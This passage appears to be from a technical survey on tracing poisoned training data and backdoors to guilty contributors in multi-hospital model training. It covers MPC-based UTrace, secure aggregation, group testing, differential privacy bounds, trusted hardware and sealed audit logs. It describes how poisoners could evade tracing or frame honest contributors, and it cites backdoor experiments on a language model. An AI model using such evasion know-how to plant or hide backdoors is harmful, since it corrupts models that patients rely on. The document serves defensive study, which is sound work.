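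In tests with the Witches' Brew attack, UTrace ranked the guilty contributor first every time, but that contributor's score exceeded the threshold in only half the cases. An arbiter who could inspect one hospital's data would therefore have picked the right hospital by choosing the top-ranked one, even when UTrace flagged nobody. Relying on the ranking this way would be safe only if the arbiter already knew that poisoning had occurred.

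The two clean-label attacks are difficult to trace with this scoring because their poisoned images differ only slightly from ordinary ones. The features of these images can therefore be much closer to those of honest images than to those of the incident. These attacks also succeed less consistently. Rose and colleagues suggest that tracing them may require more than one incident or some knowledge of the type of attack.

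### What it costs

Most of the work happens before any incident. For CIFAR-10 on a local network, UTrace took 374 hours to compute and compress the gradients, while the unlearning audit took 696 hours to prepare its altered models. These figures assume semi-honest servers, which follow the protocol but may try to learn from what they see. Protecting against servers that break the protocol raised the times to 1,372 and 2,734 hours. Rose and colleagues describe the unlearning audit's preparation as roughly equal to a full training run, so UTrace would add about half the time of a full training run, even if nothing goes wrong.

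The gap between the two methods would grow with the number of contributors. The unlearning audit needs one altered model per contributor, and making each one involves the entire dataset. The work of preparing UTrace depends on the number of checkpoints and examples, so it would be the same for 100 contributors as for ten if the total amount of data did not change.

Tracing a single incident with UTrace then took 44 to 48 seconds with semi-honest servers and just over three minutes with protection against dishonest ones. The servers exchange so many messages that network delay slows tracing greatly. When Rose and colleagues simulated a wide-area network with 80-millisecond round trips, the times rose to about 1¾ hours and just over six hours. The unlearning audit was faster at this stage because it only has to run the incident through ten models. With protection against dishonest servers,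 it took 27 seconds on the local network and 73 minutes on the slower one.

All these timings come from the UTrace paper. Lycklama and colleagues timed four other audits in Arc but not the one that scores contributors. Two of UTrace's authors, Hidde Lycklama and Anwar Hithnawi, had also worked on the unlearning audit, so the comparison is not simply one team's judgement of a rival.

### Larger models and unequal hospitals

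The models in these tests were small by current standards. The largest image classifier was a ResNet-18, and the text classifier was a fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. The main constraint is how long training takes under MPC. Lycklama and colleagues estimated that fine-tuning a language model with 85 million parameters on just 2,500 examples would take 5.4 days, even with semi-honest servers on a local network. Training a model with billions of parameters this way would take too long to be practical, even without tracing.

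Unlike real hospitals, the contributors in the tests also had nearly identical mixtures of data. If one hospital uses the same type of scanner as the hospital where the incident happened, its benign scans may share features with the incident and score higher for that reason alone. Labelling errors could have a similar effect. If an innocent hospital with 5,000 scans had mislabelled 50 malignant ones as benign, it would have more than enough to fill its top 32. FLForensics checks for a related problem by repeating its calculation with an ordinary input, but UTrace has no such step.

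A hospital's size can also distort the comparison. If the scores of clean scans followed the same bell curve everywhere, an honest hospital with 50,000 scans would have a top-32 average about a quarter higher than one with 5,000, because it has more scans that might match. In the earlier example, this would raise the larger hospital's average from 0.20 to about 0.25, much closer to Hospital 7's 0.31. A threshold chosen for contributors of equal size would then tend to miss guilty small hospitals and accuse innocent large ones. The hospitals would also struggle to set their own threshold, because the method for doing so requires models trained on data known to be clean.

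An attacker might exploit the score's reliance on similar gradients. Rose and colleagues assume that the gradients of poisoned examples align with the incident's gradient, which was true in all ten attacks they tried. They suggest that poison could instead act indirectly by changing how the earlier layers extract features. The gradients of such examples might not resemble the incident's in the last layer, which is the only layer UTrace examines on CIFAR-10.

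UTrace assumes that incident reports are honest, whereas Arc offers partial protection against dishonest ones. With each prediction, the user gets a receipt containing commitments to the training data, the model, the query and the answer, along with signatures from the parties involved. The receipt is 720 bytes for the image classifier. The servers run an audit only if the receipt is valid, so nobody can get an audit of an answer that the model never gave. But a receipt proves only that the exchange took place. A user who wanted to incriminate Hospital 3 could keep submitting altered images until the model misclassified one that resembled Hospital 3's scans, and the receipt for that image would be valid.

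## How secure aggregation and differential privacy limit tracing

FLForensics needs each hospital's updates, but secure aggregation gives the server only their sum. Differential privacy weakens the evidence in the finished model.

### How masks hide each update

In secure aggregation, each pair of participants shares random numbers, called masks, that cancel out when the server adds the updates together (Pejó, Tótth and Biczók, 2020, *Quality Inference in Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*).

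Suppose that hospitals A, B and C have updates of one number each: 4, 7 and 2. A and B share the mask 31, A and C share 18, and B and C share 52. In each pair, the first hospital adds the mask and the second subtracts it:

- A sends 4 + 31 + 18 = 53.
- B sends 7 − 31 + 52 = 28.
- C sends 2 − 18 − 52 = −68.

The three messages add up to 13, which is also 4 + 7 + 2. Real protocols hide even the rough size of an update by letting numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. If they wrapped at 100, C would send 32 instead of −68, and the total of 113 would become 13. If each mask is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 99, so is each message, whatever the update is. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026) wraps numbers at 2³², or about 4.3 billion.

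FLForensics scores a hospital by taking the inner product of its update with the incident's gradient. With a masked update, the result would be a random number. With the sum, it is

gₜ(x)ᵀ(u₁ + u₂ + u₃) = gₜ(x)ᵀu₁ + gₜ(x)ᵀu₂ + gₜ(x)ᵀu₃

which is the total for all three hospitals. A total of 13 could come from 4, 7 and 2, but equally from 0, 0 and 13 or from 20, −5 and −2. The server can tell that the round as a whole pushed the model towards "benign", but not which hospital did the pushing. If the same hospitals take part in every round, saving more rounds only gives the server more totals.

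### Asking the hospitals for scores

The server has only the models from before and after a round, but a hospital also knows its own update, so it can subtract that update from the new model and measure how the result performs (Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Leave-One-Out*). This method relies on each hospital to report its own score, and Hospital 7 would have a strong reason to lie.

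An alternative method, Everybody-Else, gives each client a score proportional to the sum of the other clients' reports. For its report, each client measures how well the new model performs compared with a model containing only that client's update, and how well the model without that update performs compared with the old model. Both differences reflect what the other clients contributed.

A false report leaves the reporter's own sum unchanged, but it can lower everybody else's. For an investigator looking for the lowest score, this is almost as damaging as raising its own would be, because Hospital 7 could climb the ranking by lowering the scores of the other nine. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues acknowledge that clients can lower one another's scores and suggest using medians or screening out unusual reports.

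They also tested whether the score could identify one client with false labels among nine. They report that this client ranked last almost as often as it did under a method with access to individual updates, but they ran the test only ten times. The score measures performance on ordinary test data, which a dormant backdoor hardly affects.

### Finding culprits from overlapping groups

*FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) uses a technique from medical screening. A laboratory can mix blood samples from several people and test the mixture, and a negative result clears everyone in it. FedGT places clients in overlapping groups and runs secure aggregation separately within each group. The server tests each group's sum for signs of poisoning, and a decoder works out which clients' poisoning would best explain the results.

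Suppose six hospitals form four groups, and hospital D is malicious:

| Group | Members | Test result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | Clean |
| 2 | A, D, E | Poisoned |
| 3 | B, D, F | Poisoned |
| 4 | C, E, F | Clean |

Group 1 clears A, B and C, and group 4 clears E and F, so only D remains. Each hospital belongs to a different pair of groups, so any single culprit produces a unique pattern. Two culprits can be impossible to identify. All four groups would test positive if A and F were both malicious, but also if B and E were. When every group tests positive, FedGT flags every client.

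The groups also reveal more than their size suggests. If each letter stands for that hospital's update, the server can add the sums of groups 1 and 2 and subtract those of groups 3 and 4:

(A + B + C) + (A + D + E) − (B + D + F) − (C + E + F) = 2A − 2F

Halving this gives the difference between A's update and F's. If F told the server its update, the server could work out A's. So although each group has three members, the hospitals have only as much privacy as in a secure aggregation between two. Xhemrishi and colleagues prove that, in general, the level of privacy equals the smallest number of clients whose updates can remain in any combination of the group sums.

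The main tests had 15 clients in eight groups of four, chosen so that no combination of group sums involved fewer than four clients. Each client's update was therefore hidden in a sum over at least four clients instead of all 15. With 30 clients in 12 groups of six, the minimum was six. With groups of one client, the scheme becomes plain federated learning.

The server tests each group by running the group's model on 100 of the server's own images. It clusters the groups by performance and a summary of each model's last layer, then treats the best-performing cluster as clean. In one set of attacks, malicious clients changed one label to another, such as melanoma to mole. The group tests were wrong 5.41% of the time on MNIST, 9.16% on CIFAR-10 and 19.53% on ISIC2019, a collection of skin images. When the attackers shifted every label instead, the error rates were 2.29%, 4.58% and 3.91%.

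These are error rates for groups, but an accusation depends on the error rate for individual clients. Xhemrishi and colleagues simulated the decoder with 5% of the group tests wrong. They report the average of missed culprits and false accusations, each divided by the number of clients. Converted to counts, their figures imply almost no mistakes among 15 clients when one is malicious, about two when three are malicious, and four or five when five are. This may be acceptable for cleaning up a model. On CIFAR-10 with five malicious clients, excluding the flagged clients reduced the attack's success from 38.4% to 5.3%, close to the 3.7% achieved by removing exactly the right five. But the model's accuracy was 76.5% instead of 80.5%, which suggests that honest clients were excluded too.

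On the skin images, FedGT sometimes flagged honest clients because their data were unusual, and the model could improve without them. A hospital with rare cases would therefore be especially at risk of being falsely accused. FedGT would also have trouble with the grey square, because its tests measured performance on ordinary images. A server that had saved the group sums could run the incident input through them later, but the FedGT experiments did not include this.

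### Evidence from changing membership

In large federations, the server often picks a random subset of clients for each round, so differences in how much the model improves from round to round can reveal something about individual clients. Pejó and colleagues gave clients data with different amounts of label noise and recorded only how much the model improved in each round. A client gained a point when it took part in a round that improved the model more than the previous one had. It lost a point when the next round improved the model more, and another when its own round made the model worse. After 100 rounds, the points ranked the clients by data quality better than chance in all 12 settings, though less accurately when there were more clients.

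Pejó and colleagues used these points to detect misbehaviour, but they also regard the leak as a flaw. The simplest remedy they propose is for everyone to take part in every round, which would stop the leak but also remove the evidence used to detect misbehaviour. Ten hospitals would probably all take part in every round anyway.

Later methods develop both ideas. *SMTFL* (2025) scores clients in groups of three and moves them to different groups in later rounds, but acknowledges that an honest client may share the blame for a malicious one. *Detect & Score* (2025) combines FedGT with the approach of Pejó and colleagues. According to Jaramillo Velez and colleagues, neither FedGT nor methods that depend on membership changing are directly suited to a consortium in which everyone takes part and wants maximum anonymity.

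### Identifying protocol violations

Some newer protocols can detect or exclude certain cheating clients without exposing honest updates. They use zero-knowledge proofs, which show that hidden data satisfy a condition without revealing the data. In *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025), each client proves that its update stays within agreed size limits. The server then obtains the sum even if some clients send invalid messages or drop out. But a malicious client can still send any update within those limits, and planting a backdoor does not require an unusually large update.

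If a protocol stops when something goes wrong without identifying who caused it, a dishonest server could fake a failure and leave honest clients under suspicion. *TAPAS* (2026), which divides the work between two servers, requires signed messages so that any interruption produces evidence of which client or server violated the protocol.

In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026), the aggregator compares the directions of the clients' updates, not only their sizes, and excludes those that differ too much. It then proves that it applied this rule correctly to the updates the clients had committed to. The proof hides which clients were excluded and how many, partly so that attackers cannot learn how close they are to the threshold. The hospitals could therefore verify that the filter had been applied correctly, but they could not find out whether it had ever rejected Hospital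 7.

These protocols can show that a client sent an invalid message or an unusual update. Like FLDetector, they can miss a hospital that follows every instruction but trains on poisoned scans. After an incident, similar proofs might let each hospital show that it calculated its FLForensics score from its committed updates. Each hospital would then reveal one number to the server instead of the whole update.

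### The limit that differential privacy puts on any test

Differential privacy limits what an investigator can learn even with unlimited computing power. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, give the usual definition. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and for any set S of possible models,

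P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

The probabilities come from the random noise in training. A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a small allowance for rare failures.

The limit on tracing follows directly. Any test that an investigator applies to the released model ends in an accusation or not, so let S be the set of models that lead to an accusation. Let D contain a poisoned record, and let D′ contain an honest record in its place. The probability on the left is then the true positive rate, and the one on the right is the false positive rate:

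true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

The table shows what this allows if the investigator accepts a false positive rate of 0.1% and δ is small enough to ignore.

| ε | e^ε | Highest possible true positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.74% |
| 4 | 55 | 5.5% |
| 6 | 403 | 40% |
| 8 | 2,981 | No limit |

At ε = 1, even the best possible test would catch at most 0.3% of the culprits. At ε = 8, the formula gives an upper limit of 298%, so the privacy guarantee no longer rules out a good test, though one may not exist.

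### Protecting one scan or a whole hospital

The definition above protects single records. If two datasets differ in k records, changing one into the other takes k single-record steps. Each step multiplies the limit on the true positive rate by e^ε, so the total factor is e^(kε), and the δ term grows as well. At ε = 1 and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the limit is 0.27% for one record and about 15% for five. For seven records it exceeds 100% and no longer restricts tracing. If Hospital 7 supplied 200 poisoned scans, a guarantee for single scans would not stop anyone from tracing them to the hospital.

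Under the stricter guarantee for whole contributors, replacing a hospital's entire dataset counts as a single change. The 0.27% limit then applies to Hospital 7 whether it poisoned one scan or all of them. With only ten hospitals, noise that hides everything one hospital contributed will probably also obscure much of what the other nine contributed.

The stricter guarantee also limits rankings. Suppose the investigator must always name one of the ten hospitals. When all ten are honest, their chances of being named average 10%. If one hospital is guilty, its chance of being named rises by at most a factor of e^ε, which is about 2.72 at ε = 1. The investigator is therefore right at most 27% of the time, averaged over the ten possible culprits, compared with 10% for a random guess.

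### The same limit on the poisoner

Differential privacy limits the attacker in the same way. Let S now be the set of models that call malignant scans with a grey square benign. If training on honest data would produce such a model with probability 0.1%, then under a guarantee of ε = 1 for whole contributors, one dishonest hospital can raise that probability to at most 0.27%. A consortium with this guarantee would therefore be very unlikely to have a backdoor, though it could hardly trace one from the model alone.

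The model would be less well protected against an attacker who worsens an existing weakness. If models trained on honest data would misread a certain scan 5% of the time, the attacker could raise this to as much as 13.6%. Patients could be harmed, and an investigator would find little evidence of the cause in the model.

Ma and colleagues score a model by how far it is from what the attacker wants. With δ = 0, poisoning k records can reduce the expected score by at most a factor of e^(kε). A hundredfold reduction therefore requires poisoning at least 47 records at ε = 0.1, but the guaranteed minimum at ε = 1 is only five. They also designed attacks on two kinds of differentially private training. The attacks worked when they could alter enough records, but they reduced the score by less than the theory allows, so the protection in practice seemed stronger than the guarantee.

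### Experiments with poisoned data

Developers often make training differentially private by clipping gradients (shortening any that exceed a fixed length) and then adding random noise. *Amulet* (2025), which describes a software library for testing how defences and attacks interact, applied this method to a language model with three billion parameters. At ε = 1, the method suppressed a backdoor planted with 67 records and reduced accuracy by less than eight percentage points. It did not stop a backdoor planted with 3,367 records. According to *Amulet*, limiting each record individually does not help because so many share a gradient direction.

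*Amulet* links this pattern to the weaker guarantee for groups, but that guarantee cannot explain why the defense succeeded against 67 records. With ε = 1, the factor for 67 records is e⁶⁷, roughly 1 followed by 29 zeros, so the theory allows the backdoor to work every time. The attack failed for some practical reason, perhaps the clipping. *Amulet* cites an earlier analysis that attributes protection against poisoning to clipping alone. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in their pretraining experiments with 250 documents, which is between the two numbers, but the settings differ too much for a direct comparison.

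Privacy noise can also protect an attacker from detection. *Your Privacy My Cloak* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that in federated learning, this noise weakened backdoors but hid the statistical differences that existing defences use to recognise poisoned updates.

### Records from before the noise

Differential privacy limits tracing only from what the training releases. If the server adds the noise, it first receives the hospitals' exact updates, and it could save copies for FLForensics to score after an incident. Apart from any effect of clipping, those scores could be as accurate as they would be without differential privacy. If each hospital adds noise before sending its update, the server never has an exact copy. The hospitals could keep their own copies, but Hospital 7 could alter its copy unless it had committed to the update during training.

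Keeping exact updates creates a privacy risk, because the published ε covers only what users can learn from the model, not what an intruder or an arbiter can learn from the saved updates. It therefore matters who holds the updates and who may open them. Even announcing that Hospital 7 was responsible releases information that the published ε does not cover. Adding noise to the verdict would not solve this, because a verdict that met the stricter guarantee at ε = 1 would again catch at most 0.27% of guilty hospitals at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

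## Running attribution inside trusted hardware

Secure aggregation and differential privacy remove evidence an investigator would want, whereas a trusted execution environment (TEE) hides the evidence but keeps it usable. A program inside the TEE can compare the scans of all ten hospitals while the operator sees only encrypted files. Gu and colleagues used a TEE for tracing in CalTrain, a 2018 prototype that they believed was the first system to combine confidential training with accountability.

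### How CalTrain works

CalTrain runs on SGX, an Intel TEE that at the time had 128 megabytes of protected memory and could not use a graphics processor (GPU). Most neural networks don't fit into that, so CalTrain keeps only the first layers inside. For the ten hospitals, the procedure would be:

1. Each hospital checks the attestation, sends its key into the TEE and uploads its encrypted scans.
2. The TEE decrypts a few scans at a time, randomly rotates or flips them, and runs them through the first layers. The resulting features leave the TEE.
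3. Ordinary hardware runs the remaining layers, calculates the loss and sends the error signal back into the TEE, which updates the first layers.
4. After training, a second TEE runs every scan through the whole network and saves a record of four items: a fingerprint, the label, the source and a hash. The fingerprint is the list of numbers that the network produces for the scan just before its final output.
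5. After an incident, the investigator computes the incident input's fingerprint and looks up the closest ones among training examples with the label that the model gave.
6. The investigator asks the hospitals for those few scans only, and checks each one against its hash.

The features that leave the TEE in step 2 could still resemble the scan. Gu and colleagues tested for this by turning the features into images and giving them to a second classifier. If it responded as it did to the original picture, the features still revealed the content. In an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, some outputs of the first three layers revealed the picture, but those from the fourth layer onwards did not. Contributors can repeat this test during training and agree to move more layers into the TEE.

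### The face-recognition test and the overhead

Gu and colleagues tested the tracing on a published face-recognition model with a backdoor. A stamp in the corner of a photograph made the model identify anyone as the actor A.J. Buckley. They fingerprinted the poisoned training images together with Buckley's ordinary ones, then looked up stamped test photographs.

The paper presents three of these lookups. For a photograph of Ridley Scott, all nine of the closest training images were poisoned. For one of Eleanor Tomlinson, six were poisoned and three were mislabelled photographs from the original dataset. For a stamped photograph of Buckley himself, all nine were ordinary pictures from his own training data, which makes sense because the model's answer was correct.

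These cases illustrate the method, but Gu and colleagues report no precision or recall. They also started from a finished model and do not describe dividing the images among contributors, so the test does not show how often CalTrain would identify the right hospital.

Training took 6% longer with two convolutional layers inside the TEE and 22% longer with all ten. With the split that the leakage test recommended, the overhead was 8.1%. The model's accuracy did not suffer. Gu and colleagues ran both the protected and the unprotected version on an ordinary processor. A GPU would greatly speed up the layers outside the TEE but not those inside it, so the relative overhead would be much higher. They also left attestation out of the prototype because of Intel's licensing rules and assumed that it had succeeded.

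### What CalTrain takes for granted

CalTrain treats similarity as a sign of causation. It measures the distance d between two normalised fingerprints. If both have length one and the angle between them is θ, then

d² = 2 − 2 cos θ

so ranking by distance is the same as ranking by cosine. With only two labels, this is nearly the ranking that UTrace, the gradient method for multi-party computation, would produce from the finished model alone. CalTrain's version has one advantage. The fingerprint of a poisoned scan does not shrink as the model learns it, so the low-loss penalty that distorts gradient scores does not arise.

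Like UTrace, it can also rank clean scans highly if they resemble the incident. It searches only data with one label, so it cannot find poisoned data with a different label.

CalTrain's operator can read the labels because the loss calculation happens outside the TEE. For the scan classifier, the operator would learn how many malignant cases each hospital had supplied. For the model that drafts discharge summaries, the labels are the words of the summaries, so the operator could read the summaries themselves. The outer layers are also unprotected from tampering, so a dishonest operator could alter them to plant a backdoor, and the fingerprint search would still return a list of hospitals.

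Finally, Gu and colleagues expect contributors to hand over the scans that an investigator demands. The hash can show that a hospital handed over a different scan, but it can't recover one that Hospital 7 says it has deleted. If copies are stored in case this happens, the consortium would have to decide in advance who may open them.

### Training on confidential GPUs

Gu and colleagues expected TEEs to eventually extend to the chips used for machine learning, and NVIDIA has since built them into its data-centre GPUs. A TEE on the main processor controls the GPU and exchanges encrypted data with it. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the first generation, the H100, left the GPU's own memory and the links between GPUs unencrypted, but the next generation encrypts both.

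The main cost is communication. GPUs that train a model together must add up their gradients at every step, and each message between them needs encrypting, decrypting and checking. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, count

4 × k × (n − 1)

such operations per training step, where n is the number of GPUs and k is the number of times they exchange gradients. On four GPUs, that is 60 operations for ResNet-50, an image classifier, but 1,704 for the language model GPT-2-XL. Sending fewer, larger messages reduces the cost considerably.

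Lee and colleagues had to emulate the encryption between GPUs because NVIDIA had not released the software for it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured the encryption directly on eight newer B200 GPUs.

| Test | Model | Training time relative to no protection |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, 4 GPUs | ResNet-50 | 3.3 times |
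| Lee and colleagues, 4 GPUs | GPT-2-XL | 41.6 times |
| Lee and colleagues, 4 GPUs, larger messages | GPT-2-XL | 3.0 times |
| Asad and Grunseid, 8 GPUs | 41 billion parameters | 1.13 times |
| Asad and Grunseid, 8 GPUs, 8-bit numbers | 41 billion parameters | 1.24 times |

The two papers used different hardware and divided the work among the GPUs differently, so the drop from 3.0 to 1.13 is only a rough measure of progress. Asad and Grunseid also work for a company called Confidential.ai, so independent measurements would be welcome. Still, a model far larger than the hospitals need can now train inside TEEs on one machine with modest overhead. Spreading the work over several machines is harder, because the protection blocks the usual direct transfers between their GPUs.

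### Gradient-based attribution inside the TEE

A confidential GPU can hold the whole network, along with the labels and the loss, so a gradient-based tracing method could run there too. Shan and colleagues' clustering and unlearning search requires access to every scan, which the program would have but no hospital does. The program could also save the order of the examples and the random numbers used in training, as MAGIC requires. Asad and Grunseid found that the protection hardly slows calculations within a GPU, so these methods, which took 11 and 15 minutes on CIFAR-10 without protection, should not take much longer with it.

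Moving data in and out of the GPU is slow because the encrypted link to the main processor carries only about ten gigabytes per second. At that speed, the 110 terabytes of full gradients in the UTrace example would take about three hours to transfer, while the 640 megabytes of compressed gradients would take less than a tenth of a second. *Traceprop* (2026) describes a suitable arrangement, in which the GPU compresses the gradients during training, keeps them in its own memory and transfers them once at the end.

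Methods that load one checkpoint after another would slow down more. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, repeatedly swapped language models in and out of an H100 and answered queries with them. The GPU handled 45% to 70% more queries without the protection. Tracing would probably slow down less than this, because it does far more calculation between swaps.

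The hardware therefore seems adequate, but as of October 2026 there appears to be no published system that runs gradient-based attribution wholly inside a TEE. The closest ones each lack a part:

- Citadel++, the system in *Protecting Confidentiality, Privacy and Integrity in Collaborative Learning* (2024), trains a joint model inside TEEs and can check the datasets there. These are checks on what goes into training, whereas traceback starts from a failure afterwards.
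- *ZK-Value* (2026) scores training examples and proves cryptographically that the scores match the data to which the contributors had committed. However, its operator sees all the data.

*Traceprop* notes a similar gap in ordinary software: attribution tools do not record where data came from, and provenance tools do not calculate attribution scores. CalTrain combined the two functions in 2018, using fingerprints instead of gradients.

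### What the answers reveal

Attestation lets a hospital verify which program is running on its scans, but the program's answers still leave the trusted execution environment (TEE). *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, lists as an open question what assurance attestation can give someone who contributes a single record.

In *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019) measured how much attribution can reveal about training data. They trained simple classifiers on 2,000 records at a time and identified the five training records that most influenced each prediction. When the prediction was for a training record, that record was often among the five, as happened for 63% of the records in a dataset of hospital patients. Because only training records can appear in the results, anyone who finds a record there can be certain that it was used in training.

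Unusual patients were the most exposed. Children under ten made up 0.2% of the hospital data, and a query about any of their records returned that record in the answer. Shokri and colleagues also designed queries to avoid records they had already found. They recovered almost all the records in datasets with many features per record.

CalTrain returns sources and distances instead of scans, but an exact copy of a training scan would still stand out, as it would in UTrace's scores for single scans. CalTrain would also return the name of the hospital that supplied it. Gu and colleagues argue that this is not a threat, because an attacker would already need a copy of the scan and contributors cannot see each other's data. But patients who change hospitals take their scans with them, and insurers may hold copies. Someone could also submit scans of 50 rare conditions and use the hospitals returned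 to learn where such patients go for treatment.

A contributor can learn about other contributors' data even if it sees only its own scores. *Threshold KNN-Shapley* (2023) examines a method that divides the credit for a prediction among the most similar training examples. A record's score depends on which similar records are in the dataset, so a change in that score can reveal someone else's data.

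### What it costs to limit the leak

One remedy is to release a single score per hospital, as UTrace does. But the investigator then no longer learns which scans to examine, and someone who compares the scores for a scan and for slightly altered copies of it might still detect an exact match. Releasing only whether a hospital exceeded the threshold would reveal even less, but it can miss many attackers. UTrace's threshold missed half of the Witches' Brew attackers that its ranking had put first.

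Limiting the number of queries doesn't make each answer less accurate. It prevents someone from mapping the consortium or reconstructing its data, but it doesn't protect an individual patient, since Shokri and colleagues needed only one query to find a record. It can also obstruct honest investigations that need several queries, such as tracing a clean-label attack from more than one incident.

The third remedy adds random noise to the scores. If each influence score lies between −1 and 1, replacing one scan changes the average of the top 32 by at most 2/32, or 0.0625. The standard method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution (a bell shape with a sharp peak) with a scale of 0.0625/ε. This makes the answer differentially private for single scans, if the model and its checkpoints are treated as fixed.

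In the earlier example, Hospital 7 had five poisoned scans and scored 0.31, while the nine honest hospitals scored 0.20 each. Without noise, Hospital 7 always ranks first. With noise at ε = 1, it would rank first only about 44% of the time. At ε = 5, it would rank first over 99% of the time, but the privacy guarantee would be much weaker, and it weakens further with every query because the ε values add up.

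Averaging over more scans would not help, because it shrinks the gap between the hospitals as much as it shrinks the noise. The gap would be easier to detect if more scans were poisoned. With 32 poisoned scans that each scored 0.9, the gap would be 0.70, and noise at ε = 1 would rarely hide it. Noise therefore makes attacks hardest to trace when they use very few examples.

### Attacks on the hardware itself

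CalTrain assumes that nobody can break into the processor. In 2025, researchers published three attacks (Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail) that use a device placed between a server's processor and its memory to capture data from a TEE. According to SecurityWeek, the first two work only with an older type of memory, but TEE.fail also affects the latest TEEs from Intel and AMD. It undermines confidential GPUs as well, because their attestation relies on the main processor's TEE. The Hacker News (2025) reports that TEE.fail can extract private signing keys, and that there is no evidence that anyone has used it outside research.

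The manufacturers do not consider this a fault they should fix. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no countermeasures, because its TEE was never meant to resist physical attacks. Intel took the same position, according to The Hacker News. The researchers recommend software changes, which would probably be expensive. The manufacturers therefore do not promise protection against an operator who keeps the server in its own building.

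The attacks could let the operator read the hospitals' scans, and they also weaken the evidence. Whoever obtains the attestation key can sign a statement that the agreed program ran when it did not. A dishonest operator could run an altered tracing program that ranked Hospital 3 first, and attach an attestation that looked valid. Hospital 3 could then fairly object that the result proves little, particularly if the operator might have planted the backdoor itself.

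Only someone with physical access to the machine could forge the result this way, so a hospital that just uploaded its data could not. If the operator rents the server from a cloud company, that company has physical control instead, and it has less reason to frame anyone.

In federated learning where every client has a trusted execution environment (TEE), each suspect controls the hardware that produces its own attestation. *ExclaveFL* (2024) points out that the usual attestation covers only the code present at the start. A client that extracts the connection's secret key from its TEE could compute its updates elsewhere and still present a correct attestation. *ExclaveFL* instead proposes signed proofs of each processing step during training.

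Some safeguards do not depend on one machine. The hospitals could exchange hashes of their data before training, and a second party could later repeat the tracing on different hardware. Repeating it takes a lot of computation for methods that retrain the model many times, so *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (2025) develops proofs that let someone check the scores without recalculating all of them. Such checks can confirm that the agreed method ran correctly, but they do not protect against a hospital that designs its data to mislead the method. Researchers have rarely considered this problem, according to *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026).

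## Sealed training records and inspection by an arbiter

Each tracing method depends on something saved during training: checkpoints for GAS, the hospitals' updates for FLForensics, and the exact order of the examples for MAGIC. The ten hospitals therefore have to agree on what to record before they start training. They also have to agree on who may open the record, because a record detailed enough to trace a fault reveals a great deal about patients.

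### What the record contains

Suppose the hospitals supply a million scans altogether and train a classifier with 11 million parameters. Training uses the scans in batches of 100, and the operator saves ten checkpoints.

| Item | Use in an investigation | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| Source label of each scan | Linking a scan to a hospital | 1 MB |
| Hash of each scan | Checking that a hospital has produced the original | 32 MB |
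| Order of the scans | Repeating the training, running MAGIC | 4 MB per pass through the data |
| Random seeds | Repeating random steps, such as rotating a scan | A few bytes |
| Ten checkpoints | Computing gradients as they were during training | 440 MB |
| Compressed gradients | Scoring scans without having the scans | 10 GB |

The code, the software versions and the type of graphics processor (GPU) belong in the record too, because they affect whether anyone can repeat the training exactly.

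An uncompressed gradient has 11 million numbers, or 44 megabytes at four bytes each. Storing one for each of a million scans at ten checkpoints would take 440 terabytes. A random projection like UTrace's could shrink each gradient to 512 numbers. At two bytes each, the total would be about 10 gigabytes, roughly 43,000 times less. There is little reason to keep the full gradients, because anyone with the scans and the checkpoints can recompute them. The compressed ones are useful if the scans are no longer available, or if recomputing gradients from them is very slow, as it is under multi-party computation (MPC).

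A plain hash does not fully hide a scan. Someone who already has a copy can hash it and check the list for a match, which would show that the scan was in the training set. In Arc, Lycklama and colleagues' framework for auditing models trained under MPC, each contributor mixes a random number into the commitment to its data and must keep that number to open the commitment later.

### Detecting changes to the record

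The simplest way to protect a log is a hash chain, in which every entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If the operator alters entry 500, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 501. Updating entry 501 to match changes its hash too, and so on to the end of the log. A hospital that kept a copy of the latest hash can therefore detect the change.

A Merkle tree is quicker to check than a long chain, which has to be recomputed in full. The operator hashes each scan, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until one hash, the root, remains. For a million scans this takes 20 levels. To prove that a scan is in the record, the operator supplies one neighbouring hash from each level, 640 bytes in all, and anyone who has the root can check the proof.

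*Making Decryption Accountable* (Ryan, 2017) uses a log of this kind. Its keeper can prove that the log contains a given entry and that the current version only adds to an earlier version, so the hospitals don't have to trust the keeper not to change or delete old entries.

However, an operator could restore yesterday's backup, erasing today's entries (a rollback). Only a hospital that already has today's root would notice, because the operator could not prove that the restored log extends it. The operator could also keep two versions of the log and show one to the hospitals and the other to the arbiter. Both versions would pass the test, because each only grows. Ryan's remedy is a trusted device that regularly signs the latest root together with an unpredictable value, such as the date and the day's closing value of a stock exchange. The hospitals can then check that the device used the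 same log as they did.

A log cannot force people to record what they do. Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018) acknowledge this limit in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*. Their system relies on the parties to report one another's omissions, and they concede that this fails when the parties collude. If Hospital 7 delivered extra scans late and the operator agreed to leave them out, the log would be consistent but incomplete. Repeating the training could still expose the omission, because the recorded scans alone would probably not produce the same model.

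### Sharing the key

The operator can encrypt the record, but somebody must be able to decrypt it after an incident. Key escrow allows this by leaving the key with other parties for use under agreed conditions. To avoid trusting any one of them, the hospitals can split the key into five shares, so that any three are enough to recover it but two reveal nothing about it.

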